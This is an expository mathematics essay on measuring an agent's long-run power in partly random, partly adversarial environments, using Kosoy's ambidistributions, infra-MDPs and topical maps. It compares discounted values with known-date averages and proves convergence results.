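# Does an agent's long-run power have a limit when its environment is partly random and partly adversarial?

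## Measuring what an agent can guarantee

An agent's power over a system is its ability to bring about whatever it might want there. We can represent a goal by assigning a value to each possible state of the system, and measure the agent's power to achieve that goal by the largest expected value it can guarantee. This amount depends on the goal, so the full measure of power is a function that takes any goal and returns the expected value the agent can guarantee.

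Part of the environment responds to the agent's choices, and part follows known probabilities, as a fair die does. The rest has no known probabilities. A guarantee must hold however that part turns out, so it is modeled as if an adversary controlled it, whether or not one exists.

What an agent can bring about by tomorrow may differ greatly from what it can bring about in the long run. The usual way to handle this is to give later dates less weight than earlier ones. The measure of power then depends on how patient the agent is. The question is whether it approaches a limit or keeps fluctuating as patience grows without bound. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, studies this question in a note on *ambidistributions*, Kosoy's name for functions of the kind just described. Much of the relevant mathematics is older and comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced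 games with a changing state in 1953.

### States, actions and patience

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. ("Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.) For example, a captain's boat may be in harbour, at sea or wrecked. In harbour, the captain can stay put or sail, which puts the boat at sea by the next day. At sea, the captain can head back or drop anchor. Heading back brings the boat into harbour with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at sea. Dropping anchor keeps it at sea with probability 0.8 and wrecks it with probability 0.2. A wreck remains a wreck whatever the captain does, so it is an *absorbing state*, one that the system never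 leaves.

This description deliberately leaves out what the captain wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical study of what the best plans for different goals have in common, earlier took the same approach. It starts with a "rewardless" MDP, which has only states, actions and transitions, and any reward function can then be added. In one example, a path forks, and the right side of the map contains a copy of the left side. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and more reward functions have optimal policies that go right than optimal policies that go left. This result describes many goals collectively, as do measures that average power over many goals. An ambidistribution records a separate figure for each goal.

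A goal here is a *payoff function* u, which assigns a number u(s) to each state s. For a captain who wants to be in harbour, u might be 1 in harbour and 0 elsewhere. From the open sea, that captain can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.7 for the next day by heading back, but only 0 by dropping anchor. A captain who likes being at sea has a different u and drops anchor.

When payoffs arrive day after day, something must weigh the days against each other. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of tomorrow relative to today. If the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted average payoff is

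(1 − γ) · [u(s₀) + γu(s₁) + γ²u(s₂) + …].

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one, so a payoff of 5 every day has a discounted average of 5 for any γ. Without this factor, the total would grow without bound as γ approached 1, leaving no finite limit to study.

Suppose an agent must choose between one unit of payoff today and nothing afterwards, or nothing for ten days and then one unit every day for ever. At γ = 0.5 the single unit is worth 0.5 and the endless stream about 0.001. At γ = 0.9 the single unit is worth 0.1 and the stream about 0.35. As γ tends to 1, the value of the single unit tends to 0 and the value of the stream tends to 1. The weight on any fixed stretch of early days also tends to 0. The first ten days carry about 65 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.9 but less than 10 per cent at γ = 0.99. So "long-run power" means power measured with γ close to 1, where no particular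 day carries much weight.

### Worst cases

In an ordinary MDP, everything the agent does not choose has a known probability. The *zero-sum game* is the opposite extreme, where an opponent controls everything the agent does not choose and gains whatever the agent loses. For example, an agent sets a switch to 0 or 1 while an opponent sets a dial to 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's choice. The agent receives 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ. A definite choice guarantees the agent nothing, because the opponent could have picked the other setting. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to decide, the switch matches the dial half the time whatever the opponent does, which guarantees the agent 0.5 on average. The opponent can also toss a fair coin, which holds the agent to 0.5 on average whatever the agent does. Game theorists call this shared amount the *minimax value* of the game.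 John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a minimax value, provided that both sides may randomise.

The result depends on neither side seeing the other's choice before making its own. The agent can guarantee only 0 if the opponent sees the switch before setting the dial, but it can guarantee 1 if it sees the dial before setting the switch. A statement about what an agent can guarantee must therefore specify who moves when, and with what information.

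Most real situations fall between the two extremes, with the agent knowing something about the probabilities but not enough to determine them. *Imprecise Probabilities* (González-Bravo and López, 2024) gives the example of a bag of 100 gummies, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are green or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 0.3, the probability of green is some number β between 0 and 0.7, and the probability of yellow is 0.7 − β. The available information doesn't favour any particular β, so González-Bravo and López keep the whole set of distributions, one for each β.

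A set of this kind is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. Closed means that the set contains its own boundary, which ensures that a worst case exists and is not merely approached. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. Requiring convexity makes no difference when only the worst case matters. The expected payoff under a mixture lies between the expected payoffs under the distributions being mixed, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

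The worst-case value of a bet is its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the credal set. A bet that pays one euro on red has a worst-case value of 0.3. Bets on green and on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0, since the bag may hold no gummies of that colour. But a bet on "green or yellow" is worth 0.7 under every distribution in the set, which is more than the two separate values combined. No single probability distribution can reproduce these figures, because the probabilities of exclusive events add up. González-Bravo and López report that people offered the three single-colour bets usually prefer red and are indifferent between the other two. No single distribution can justify that preference, because at least one of green and yellow must have a probability of 0.35 or more, which is higher than red's 0.3. The experiments show that people often reason as if from a worst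 case. The best argument that they sometimes should concerns environments that can respond to the person betting.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives such an argument. It is an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning with credal sets that grew out of Kosoy's research. In its example, there are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask Bob. Bob can decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He holds a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and assumes that his bet influences neither. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question he must consider one of the answers at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting, and he bets. But he would answer both questions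 correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask the one he would get wrong. His true expectation is ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid faces the same offer. Her credal set contains every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. For each betting plan, the set contains a distribution under which the plan loses money on average. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

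Omega is contrived, but the difficulty behind it is general. An agent smaller than its world cannot have an exact model of that world among its hypotheses, and the world includes any other agents that model it. A credal set lets the agent commit to what it knows and leave the rest open. The adversary can choose only from within this set, so worst-case evaluation is not blanket pessimism. In the bag of gummies, for example, no choice of β lowers the chance of red. Worst-case evaluation gives a lower bound on how well the agent will do. The agent may well do much better, and the guarantee does not indicate how likely that is.

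### Ambidistributions

Choice, chance and ignorance can now go into one object. With finitely many states a payoff function is just a list of numbers, and an *ambidistribution* is a function Q that assigns to each payoff function u a number Q(u), subject to three conditions:

- It is monotone: if u ≤ v in every state, then Q(u) ≤ Q(v).
- It is positively homogeneous: Q(λu) = λQ(u) for every λ ≥ 0.
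- It is constant-additive: Q(u + c) = Q(u) + c for every constant c.

Read Q(u) as the expected payoff that an agent with goal u can guarantee, and all three are hard to dispute. Raising the payoff in some states cannot hurt. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the guarantee by a hundred and changes nothing else. A bonus that arrives in every state raises the guarantee by exactly the bonus. (Kosoy's definition also covers infinite state spaces, provided that they are compact, and there it applies to continuous payoff functions.)

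Two useful facts follow at once. By homogeneity with λ = 0, a payoff of zero everywhere has a guarantee of 0, so by constant-additivity a constant payoff c has a guarantee of c. Since u lies between its own minimum and maximum, monotonicity gives

min u ≤ Q(u) ≤ max u.

Q is also *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that if two payoff functions u and v differ by at most d in every state, their guarantees differ by at most d. Since u ≤ v + d everywhere, monotonicity and constant-additivity give Q(u) ≤ Q(v) + d. Exchanging u and v gives Q(v) ≤ Q(u) + d. Small errors in describing a goal therefore produce only small errors in the measure of power over it.

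Both bounds on Q(u) are ambidistributions. Q(u) = max u describes an agent with full control, who can put the system in the best state for any goal. Q(u) = min u describes an agent with no control and no information, for whom any goal may turn out as badly as possible. The expected value of u under one fixed distribution lies between these bounds and describes an agent who knows the odds exactly but has no control.

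In a simple example, the agent sets a switch, a fair coin is flipped, and an unknown party sets a dial. Each shows 0 or 1, and the payoff is their sum. The agent sets the switch to 1, the coin adds 0.5 on average, and the dial adds nothing in the worst case. The agent can therefore guarantee an *expected* payoff of 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, although the actual payoff can be as low as 1 if the coin shows 0. It doesn't matter here whether the unknown party moves first or last, because each value is added separately.

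The table compares this agent with one that controls all three parts, one that knows and controls nothing, and one that only watches three fair coins.

| Payoff | Full control | No control, no odds | Three fair coins | Switch, coin and dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dial | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of the three | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the goal is the sum alone, the agent with the switch does no better than the onlooker, even though only the first can act. The difference shows only when the goal changes, so the measure has to cover every goal. The table also shows that power in this sense is only partly ordered. A natural definition counts one ambidistribution as at least as powerful as another if it guarantees at least as much for every payoff function. Full control then ranks highest and the second column lowest, but the remaining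 two are not comparable, because the agent with the switch does better when the switch matters and worse when the dial does.

Ambidistributions do not add up as expected values do. If one payoff is 1 when the dial shows 1, and another is 1 when the dial shows 0, the agent can guarantee only 0 of each. Their sum is 1 in every state, so the agent can guarantee 1 of the sum. With the switch in place of the dial, the agent can guarantee 1 of either payoff but still only 1 of their sum, because the switch cannot be in two positions at once. Ignorance therefore makes the guarantee for the sum larger than the separate guarantees added together, while control makes it smaller. A system that contains both has a Q that is neither convex nor concave, and many standard optimisation methods rely on one or the other.

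One might worry that the three conditions are too loose, and admit functions that do not describe any agent's situation. They do not. Every ambidistribution arises from a menu of credal sets: the agent picks a set from the menu, the adversary picks a distribution from that set, and a random draw from the distribution settles the state. Kosoy states this correspondence in general, and with finitely many states the argument is short. For each goal w, put on the menu the set of all distributions under which w has an expected value of at least Q(w). An agent with goal u can pick the set that belongs to u, and so secure at least Q(u). Could it do better with the set that belongs to some other goal w? If so, u would have an expected value of at least Q(u) + ε under every distribution in that set, for some ε > 0. By the duality theorem of linear programming, there would then be a number λ ≥ 0 such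 that

u − Q(u) ≥ λ(w − Q(w)) + ε in every state.

Applying Q to both sides gives 0 on the left and ε on the right, which contradicts monotonicity. So the menu yields exactly Q(u) for every u.

Zero-sum games with hidden moves also yield ambidistributions. Any rule that turns a choice by the agent and a choice by the environment into an outcome defines an ambidistribution Q, where Q(u) is the minimax value of the game with payoff u. Scott Garrabrant calls such a rule a *Cartesian frame*, a model of agency built from the options on each side. Kosoy mentions the connection as worth exploring.

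### The one-step map

It remains to put the system in motion. An *infra-MDP* is a Markov decision process in which each state s and action a leads to a credal set K(s, a) of distributions over the next state, instead of to a single distribution. If all the credal sets contain just one distribution, it is an ordinary MDP again. From state s, an agent that cares only about tomorrow's payoff u can guarantee

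T(s; u) = max over actions a of [ min over distributions p in K(s, a) of the expected value of u under p ].

The function Tu assigns this number to each state s and is itself a payoff function. The map T that turns u into Tu is called the *one-step map*. It takes a payoff function for tomorrow's state and gives its value today in each state.

The captain's boat becomes an infra-MDP if heading back succeeds with an uncertain probability between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the wind, and everything else stays the same. If a captain at sea wants to be in harbour, heading back gives a chance of 0.5 in the worst case and dropping anchor gives none, so the guarantee is 0.5. If the captain wants to be at sea, the worst case for heading back is a 0.9 chance of reaching harbour, which leaves only a 0.1 chance of staying at sea. Dropping anchor gives 0.8, so the guarantee is 0.8. The worst cases for heading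 back are at opposite ends of the interval for the two goals, so no single "true worst" distribution can replace the credal set and turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP.

In each state s, the rule that sends u to T(s; u) is an ambidistribution, because expected values satisfy the three conditions, and both the minimum over a credal set and the maximum over actions preserve them. An infra-MDP therefore amounts to one ambidistribution per state. Mathematicians call maps like T topical maps and have studied them using only the facts that they preserve order and commute with adding a constant.

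The order of max and min in the formula means that the adversary responds to the action actually taken. An agent therefore gains nothing by picking its action at random, since the adversary sees the result of the draw before responding. The model can still capture the 0.5 that a coin toss was worth in the matching game. If the agent has a coin whose fall the opponent cannot foresee, the toss can be added as another action. In the matching game, "set the switch to 1" and "set the switch to 0" each lead to the set of all distributions over match and mismatch, while "toss the coin" leads to the single distribution that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The maximum over the three actions is then 0.5, which agrees with the minimax value. Allowing every possible bias of the coin would require infinitely many actions, one for each bias.

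Applying the map twice covers two days. For the captain who wants to be in harbour, Tu is 1 in harbour, 0.5 at sea and 0 for a wreck. The second application of T uses these numbers as tomorrow's payoffs. From the sea, heading back in the worst wind gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while dropping anchor gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So the captain can guarantee a 0.75 chance of being in harbour on the second day. A third application gives 0.875, and n applications give 1 − 0.5ⁿ. In general, applying T to u n times, written Tⁿu, gives what the agent can guarantee of u at date n. For each starting state, the rule that takes u to this guarantee is again an ambidistribution. Kosoy combines these dated guarantees into one discounted measure and claims that it always converges as γ tends to 1, but warns at the start of the note that not all of its proofs are written out in detail.

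## Two ways to add up power over time

To combine the guarantees for different dates into one measure, Kosoy weights each guarantee by its date and adds them up:

φ(γ) = (1 − γ) · [T⁰(s₀) + γT¹(s₀) + γ²T²(s₀) + …].

Here s₀ is the starting state, and Tⁿ(s₀) is the ambidistribution that takes a goal u to Tⁿu(s₀), the guarantee of u at date n. The weights sum to one, and a weighted average of ambidistributions is also an ambidistribution, so φ(γ) is a measure of power. According to Kosoy's Claim 2, φ(γ) always has a limit as γ tends to 1.

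Kosoy also remarks that φ(γ) is the counterpart, for infra-MDPs, of the set of state occupancy measures of an ordinary MDP. But the formula and the remark describe different quantities, which can remain far apart no matter how patient the agent becomes. Kosoy's note does not compare them, but the comparison takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Occupancy measures

Suppose an agent in an ordinary MDP follows a fixed policy. Its *occupancy measure* is the share of discounted time that it spends in each state:

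d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γⁿ · (probability of being in s at date n).

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, explain the occupancy measure d using a random date. If we draw date n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ, then d(s) is the probability that the system is in state s on the drawn date. The policy's discounted average payoff is the sum of d(s)u(s) over all states, so for any goal, the occupancy measure is all we need to know about the policy.

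Other policies have other occupancy measures. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of all occupancy measures over states and actions as the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy. This set is therefore a convex polytope, and so is the set of occupancy measures over states alone. The agent's best result for a goal u is the maximum of the sum of d(s)u(s) over all d in the polytope for states. A function that takes each goal to this maximum would be a natural analogue of the polytope, and it is an ambidistribution.

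It is not φ(γ), however. Write E[u(sₙ)] for the expected payoff at date n under a given policy. The maximum over the polytope is

max over policies of (1 − γ) · Σ γⁿ E[u(sₙ)],

while in an ordinary MDP Kosoy's formula gives

(1 − γ) · Σ γⁿ · (max over policies of E[u(sₙ)]).

The *discounted value* has the maximum outside the sum, so the agent must use one policy for all dates. The *known-date average* has the maximum inside the sum, so the agent may use a different policy for each date, as if it knew beforehand which date would count.

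### The discounted value in an infra-MDP

The discounted value carries over to infra-MDPs. It is the largest discounted average payoff that the agent can guarantee with one strategy, whatever the adversary does within its credal sets. If v(s) is this amount from state s, then

v = (1 − γ)u + γT(v).

Today's payoff has weight 1 − γ. The later days have a total weight of γ and form the same problem starting from tomorrow's state, where the agent can guarantee v. Counting today's payoff and the later days together, the agent can guarantee T(v) from today's state.

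For each γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. T is 1-Lipschitz, so applying the right-hand side to two payoff functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. This rules out two different solutions, and it means that repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to the solution. The equation goes back to Shapley. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, derives it for games in which both sides move at once and shows that each side has an optimal *stationary* strategy, which depends only on the current state.

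Operations researchers call infra-MDPs robust MDPs, and use them when they estimate transition probabilities from limited data. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, explain how to turn them into stochastic games with the adversary as the second player. When each state-action pair has its own credal set, as here, the agent has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy.

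The discounted value also meets the three conditions for an ambidistribution. If v solves the equation for u, then v + c solves it for u + c, and λv solves it for λu. Raising u cannot lower v, because each substitution preserves order. The definition of an ambidistribution therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

### An example where they differ

The agent moves from s₀ to either G or B. It then has no more choices, and the system alternates between G and B forever. The goal u is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere.

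Take the known-date average first. An agent that must be at G on an odd date moves to G, and one that must be there on an even date moves to B. Either way it succeeds with certainty, so Tⁿu(s₀) = 1 for every n from 1 on. At date 0 the guarantee is 0, since the agent is still at s₀. The known-date average is therefore

(1 − γ) · (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = γ,

which tends to 1.

For the discounted value, the equation gives v(G) = (1 − γ) + γv(B) and v(B) = γv(G), so v(G) = 1/(1 + γ) and v(B) = γ/(1 + γ). Moving to G is better only because the agent then collects its first payoff a day earlier. The value from the start is v(s₀) = γv(G) = γ/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2 as γ tends to 1.

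No occupancy measure comes close to the known-date figure. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires a valid occupancy measure to obey a flow-conservation rule. The weight on a state must equal γ times the weight that flows into it from the day before, plus 1 − γ if it is the starting state. Every day at G leads to a day at B, so B has at least γ times the weight of G, and G can have at most 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight. As γ tends to 1, the occupancy measures of the two deterministic policies both approach half at G and half at B.

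Whatever the agent's goal, expressed as a payoff function u, the known-date average tends to the larger of u(G) and u(B), as it would if the agent fully controlled the state. The discounted value tends to the average of the two payoffs, which is what an agent with no influence would expect if the state were decided by a fair coin.

### Where the gap comes from

Substituting the equation for v into itself gives

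v = (1 − γ)u + γT((1 − γ)u + γT(…)).

If T(u + w) always equaled T(u) + T(w), we could expand the brackets and get Kosoy's sum. This works when chance alone drives the system, because expected values add up. Control and ignorance break additivity in opposite directions, as in the earlier switch and dial examples. In an ordinary MDP, the known-date average is at least as large as the discounted value. If the agent has no choices and an adversary picks from the credal sets, it is at most as large. Suppose the environment, rather than the agent, chooses whether to start at G or B. For any date announced in advance, it can choose the start that puts the system at B on that date. The known-date average is therefore 0, even though the system spends half its time at G from either start.

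For the captain's boat, the two measures agree exactly when the captain wants to be in harbour, because the best plan (heading back and staying there) and the least helpful wind are the same for every date. They differ when the captain wants to be at sea. A captain who knows the date can head for harbour, wait there safely and sail the day before, and so almost certainly be at sea on a distant date. Without a date to aim for, a patient captain keeps heading back and sailing out again, never dropping anchor because each day at anchor risks a wreck. The worst wind is now the one that brings the boat home with probability 0.9, because it shortens the time at sea. For γ above 7/9, the equation gives v = 1/(1 + 0.9γ) at sea, which tends to about 0.53 as γ approaches 1.

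| Situation | Known-date, γ = 0.9 | Known-date, limit | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses G or B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Environment chooses G or B | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Captain at sea wants harbour | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Captain at sea wants to be at sea | 0.97 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The two limits agree if u ≤ Tu in every state, meaning that the agent can always keep the expected payoff from falling from one day to the next. Tⁿu then rises with n towards some limit w, and the known-date average also tends to w. With a single strategy, the agent can aim for a distant date N and then hold what it has. This secures an expected payoff of at least Tᴺu(s₀) on every later date, and the days before N have little weight in the discounted value when γ is close to 1. The discounted value cannot exceed w, because w = T(w) and w ≥ u. The captain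 who wants harbour meets the condition, but the captain who wants to be at sea does not, since no action is certain to keep the boat there.

The closest published parallel is *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (T'Joens and De Bock, 2021), which studies systems with credal sets but no agent. One example has two states, a and b. From a the next state may follow any distribution, and from b the system always returns to a. The highest possible probability of being in b at a given date is 1 for all distant dates, but the highest possible share of time in b tends to only 1/2, because every day in b is followed by a day in a. If we treat the freedom at a as an agent's choice, the agent chooses again each time it returns to a, so the gap between these two values does not depend on an irreversible first move. T'Joens and De Bock compute the single-date value by applying T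 repeatedly, and the time average by repeatedly applying T and adding the current payoff. They point out that researchers often use single-date limits to describe long-run averages, even though the resulting bounds can be far too wide.

### Knowing the date

The random date that Milosevic and Scherf use also explains the difference exactly. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto, 2018) lists three equivalent interpretations of discounting: impatience, weights that decline from date to date, and a constant chance each day that the game stops. Under the third interpretation, suppose the agent is rewarded only for the state on the final day. It can guarantee the discounted value if nobody knows the final day in advance, and the known-date average if both sides learn it before play begins.

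Advance notice alone would not create a lasting gap in these examples. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study games of random length in which payoffs add up until the end. They assume that the game has a *uniform value*, an amount that each side can secure, up to any small error, with one strategy for all sufficiently long games. They prove that the total payoff, divided by the expected length, then tends to this value as the expected length grows, whatever the players learn about the length along the way. An agent choosing between G and B gains a great deal from hearing that the game will last exactly 1,000 days if only day 1,000 counts, but very little if every day counts.

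### What a limit of discounted values must satisfy

Suppose that the discounted value converges to some v* as γ tends to 1. In the equation v = (1 − γ)u + γT(v), the first term then vanishes, and T(v) tends to T(v*) because T is 1-Lipschitz. Hence

v* = T(v*).

A single day's payoff is negligible to a very patient agent, so its long-run prospects today must equal the best long-run prospects it can guarantee for tomorrow. *Ergodicity conditions for zero-sum games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2014) gives a short proof of the corresponding result for undiscounted averages. If the average payoff per day converges as the number of days grows, its limit is a fixed point of the one-step map without payoffs.

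The known-date limit does not always have this property. In the example with G and B, the limit is 1 at s₀. From G, the guarantees for successive dates are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so their average tends to 1/2. The average from B also tends to 1/2. Applying T to these limits gives 1/2 at s₀ rather than 1. By this measure, the agent loses half its power on the first day, even though it made the best available move and nothing went wrong.

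The limit of discounted values must pass this test, but other functions can pass it too. For example, every constant payoff function is a fixed point of T. For the captain who wants to be at sea, the known-date limit (1 in harbour and at sea, 0 for a wreck) is also a fixed point, but the discounted value tends to 0.53 in harbour and at sea.

The discounted value is the better measure of long-run power. An agent acts only once at each date, and what it does today constrains what it can do later. The known-date average adds up the results of plans that the agent could never carry out together. It does measure the ability to bring about a chosen state at a date known in advance, so it would suit an agent that faces a single deadline and learns of it in time. But it does not correspond to the occupancy measures in Kosoy's remark, or to payoffs that arrive day after day.

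The agent chooses whether the system visits G on odd or even dates, but the limit of 1/2 does not show this choice because a goal that depends only on G and B cannot distinguish odd dates from even ones. If the description of the state also includes whether the date is odd or even, the agent can guarantee a limit of 1/2 for either "at G on an odd date" or "at G on an even date", but each requires a different first move. The discounted value then reflects this choice and still does not count the agent as being at G all the time.

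Convergence has to be checked separately for each measure, because the known-date average depends on how the sequence u, Tu, T²u, … behaves, while the discounted value solves a different equation for each γ. With finitely many states, the known-date average always converges, as Claim 2 requires, but the discounted value can fail to converge when both sides have infinitely many moves.

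## Order-preserving maps and the behaviour of their iterates

The known-date average converges if T preserves order, adding a constant to u adds the same constant to Tu, and there are finitely many states. The proof uses almost nothing else about the actions, credal sets and probabilities behind T.

### Topical maps

A *topical map* f turns a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers and satisfies two conditions:

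- If x ≤ y in every entry, then f(x) ≤ f(y) in every entry.
- If we add a constant c to every entry of x, every entry of f(x) also rises by c.

These two conditions made ambidistributions 1-Lipschitz, and the same argument applies to each entry of f. Applying f to two lists therefore never increases their *sup-norm* distance, which is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. A map with this property is *nonexpansive*. *On the dynamics of sup-norm non-expansive maps* (Lemmens and Scheutzow, 2005) shows that f is topical exactly when it satisfies a one-sided version of this property: the largest entry of f(x) − f(y) never exceeds the largest entry of x − y.

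The one-step map T is topical because each of its entries is an ambidistribution. Also, T(0) = 0, so the iterates Tⁿu stay between the smallest and largest values of u. Other topical maps, such as x → x + 1, can have unbounded iterates.

Conversely, every topical map is the one-step map of some game with payments. For each state s,

f(x)(s) = max over lists y of [ min over states j of ( x(j) + f(y)(s) − y(j) ) ].

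To check the formula, let m be the smallest entry of x − y. Then x ≥ y + m, so f(x)(s) ≥ f(y)(s) + m, and choosing y = x gives equality. In the game, the agent names a list y, the environment picks the next state j, and the agent receives f(y)(s) − y(j). *Tropical polyhedra are equivalent to mean payoff games* (2009) credits the observation to Rubinov and Singer and, independently, to Gunawardena and Sparrow. The drawback, as Vigeral (2017) points out in *Problèmes asymptotiques pour les jeux répétés à somme nulle*, is that the action sets are not compact and the payments are unbounded. No payments are needed when the map also scales with the payoff, as T does, because the menus of credal sets from the first section already represent it.

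### Guarantees at distant dates

If the iterates of a sup-norm nonexpansive map on lists of d numbers stay bounded, they approach a periodic orbit. For T, this means there are a period p and payoff functions w₀, w₁, …, w₍p₋₁₎ such that Tⁿu converges to wᵣ along the dates n that leave remainder r when divided by p. The amount the agent can guarantee at a distant date therefore depends only on that remainder, up to a vanishing error.

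The theorem relies on the shape of the sup-norm's unit ball, which is a cube. Nonexpansiveness alone would not be enough. For example, rotating a plane by an irrational fraction of a full turn preserves ordinary distance and keeps every orbit bounded, but no point except the centre ever returns to where it started. Lemmens and Scheutzow note that the theorem's conclusion holds for any norm whose unit ball is a polyhedron, citing Weller's 1987 thesis and a 1990 paper by Roger Nussbaum.

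Lemmens and Scheutzow also prove that the period of a topical map on n entries is at most the binomial coefficient "n choose ⌊n/2⌋", the number of ways to pick half of the entries (rounded down). This is 2 for two states, 3 for three, 6 for four and 252 for ten. The proof starts from the fact that no list in a periodic orbit lies entirely above another. If Tᵏw ≥ w, then applying Tᵏ repeatedly gives a rising sequence that must eventually return to w, so all its terms are equal. They then label each list in the orbit with a set of entries so that no label contains another. By Sperner's theorem, there are at most "n choose ⌊n/2⌋" such labels.

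This bound depends strongly on the map preserving order. For sup-norm nonexpansive maps in general, Lemmens and Scheutzow prove only that the period is at most the largest of the numbers 2ᵏ · (n choose k), which is 32 for n = 4. Nussbaum conjectured that the true bound is 2ⁿ. *Real analytic nonexpansive maps on polyhedral normed spaces* (2024) confirms the conjecture for real analytic maps. Most maps built from maxima and minima have kinks, so this result does not cover them.

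The topical bound is sharp, and an example of Gunawardena and Sparrow that attains it is also an infra-MDP. For four states, arrange the six pairs of states in a cycle:

12 → 13 → 14 → 23 → 24 → 34 → 12.

In state s, the agent may name any pair whose successor in the cycle contains s. The environment then moves the system to either state of the named pair. To guarantee being in state 1 or 2 tomorrow, the agent must name the pair 12, because every other pair contains 3 or 4 and the environment would pick that state. It can name 12 only in states 1 and 3, since the successor of 12 is 13. So if u is 1 on the pair 12 and 0 elsewhere, Tu is 1 on the pair 13 and 0 elsewhere, T²u is 1 on 14, and T⁶u = u. From state 1, the agent can guarantee success at dates 0, 1 and 2, but not at 3, 4 and 5, and then again at date 6. This period of six is longer than chance alone can produce with four states, where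 the maximum is four.

### Why the known-date average converges

The rest of the proof is a calculation with weights. In the known-date average, the dates r, r + p, r + 2p and so on have a total weight of

(1 − γ) · (γʳ + γʳ⁺ᵖ + γʳ⁺²ᵖ + …) = (1 − γ)γʳ / (1 − γᵖ),

which tends to 1/p as γ tends to 1. Each remainder ends up with the same weight. The difference between Tⁿu and its periodic orbit is small except on some fixed stretch of early dates, and the weight of that stretch tends to 0. Therefore

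(1 − γ) · Σ γⁿTⁿu → (w₀ + w₁ + … + w₍p₋₁₎) / p.

In the four-state game, each state belongs to three of the six pairs, so the limit is 1/2 from every state.

This proves Kosoy's Claim 2 for every system with finitely many states. The action sets can be infinite, the two sides can move at once, and a best action need not exist, provided that we replace the maximum by a least upper bound. The known-date averages are 1-Lipschitz in u, so they converge uniformly over all goals with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit still satisfies the three conditions for an ambidistribution.

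### Growth rates

The discounted value does not come from the sequence Tⁿu, because its payoffs accumulate along the way. The matching map is the *Shapley operator*

Ψ(v) = u + T(v),

which adds today's payoff to what the agent can guarantee of v tomorrow. Starting from zero, Ψ(0) = u is the guaranteed total for one day, Ψ²(0) = u + T(u) is the total for two days, and Ψⁿ(0) is the total for n days. Dividing by n gives the *n-stage average value*, which weights n days equally and ignores the rest. Its limit at a state, if there is one, is the state's *growth rate*. Mathematicians also use the name "cycle time", which comes from scheduling, where the entries of the list are the times at which events occur. *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020) applies these maps to emergency call centres.

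Ψ is topical, but its iterates usually grow without bound, so the periodic-orbit theorem no longer applies. Something weaker still holds. Let tₙ be the largest entry of Ψⁿ(0), the total that the agent can guarantee over n days from the most favourable start. After the first m days of a longer run the system is in some state, and the next n days cannot guarantee more from there than from the most favourable state. Hence

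t₍m₊n₎ ≤ tₘ + tₙ.

This inequality implies that tₙ/n converges. Any long horizon divides into blocks of n days and a remainder, and each block adds at most tₙ, so the long-run average cannot exceed tₙ/n. Since this is true for every n, the averages converge to their greatest lower bound. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the averages for the least favourable start also converge. The fastest and slowest growth rates over states therefore always exist.

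The best starting state might change with the horizon, but the agent does not need to change its start to achieve the fastest growth rate. Gaubert and Gunawardena prove in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions* that some single state guarantees at least the fastest rate, on average, over every number of days. That state's growth rate therefore exists and equals the fastest rate. Similarly, some state, possibly the same one, has a growth rate equal to the slowest rate. When there are only two states, it follows that both have growth rates. If one has the fastest rate and the other the slowest, both averages converge. If the same state has both, the fastest and slowest rates are equal, so the other state's average must converge to that rate too.

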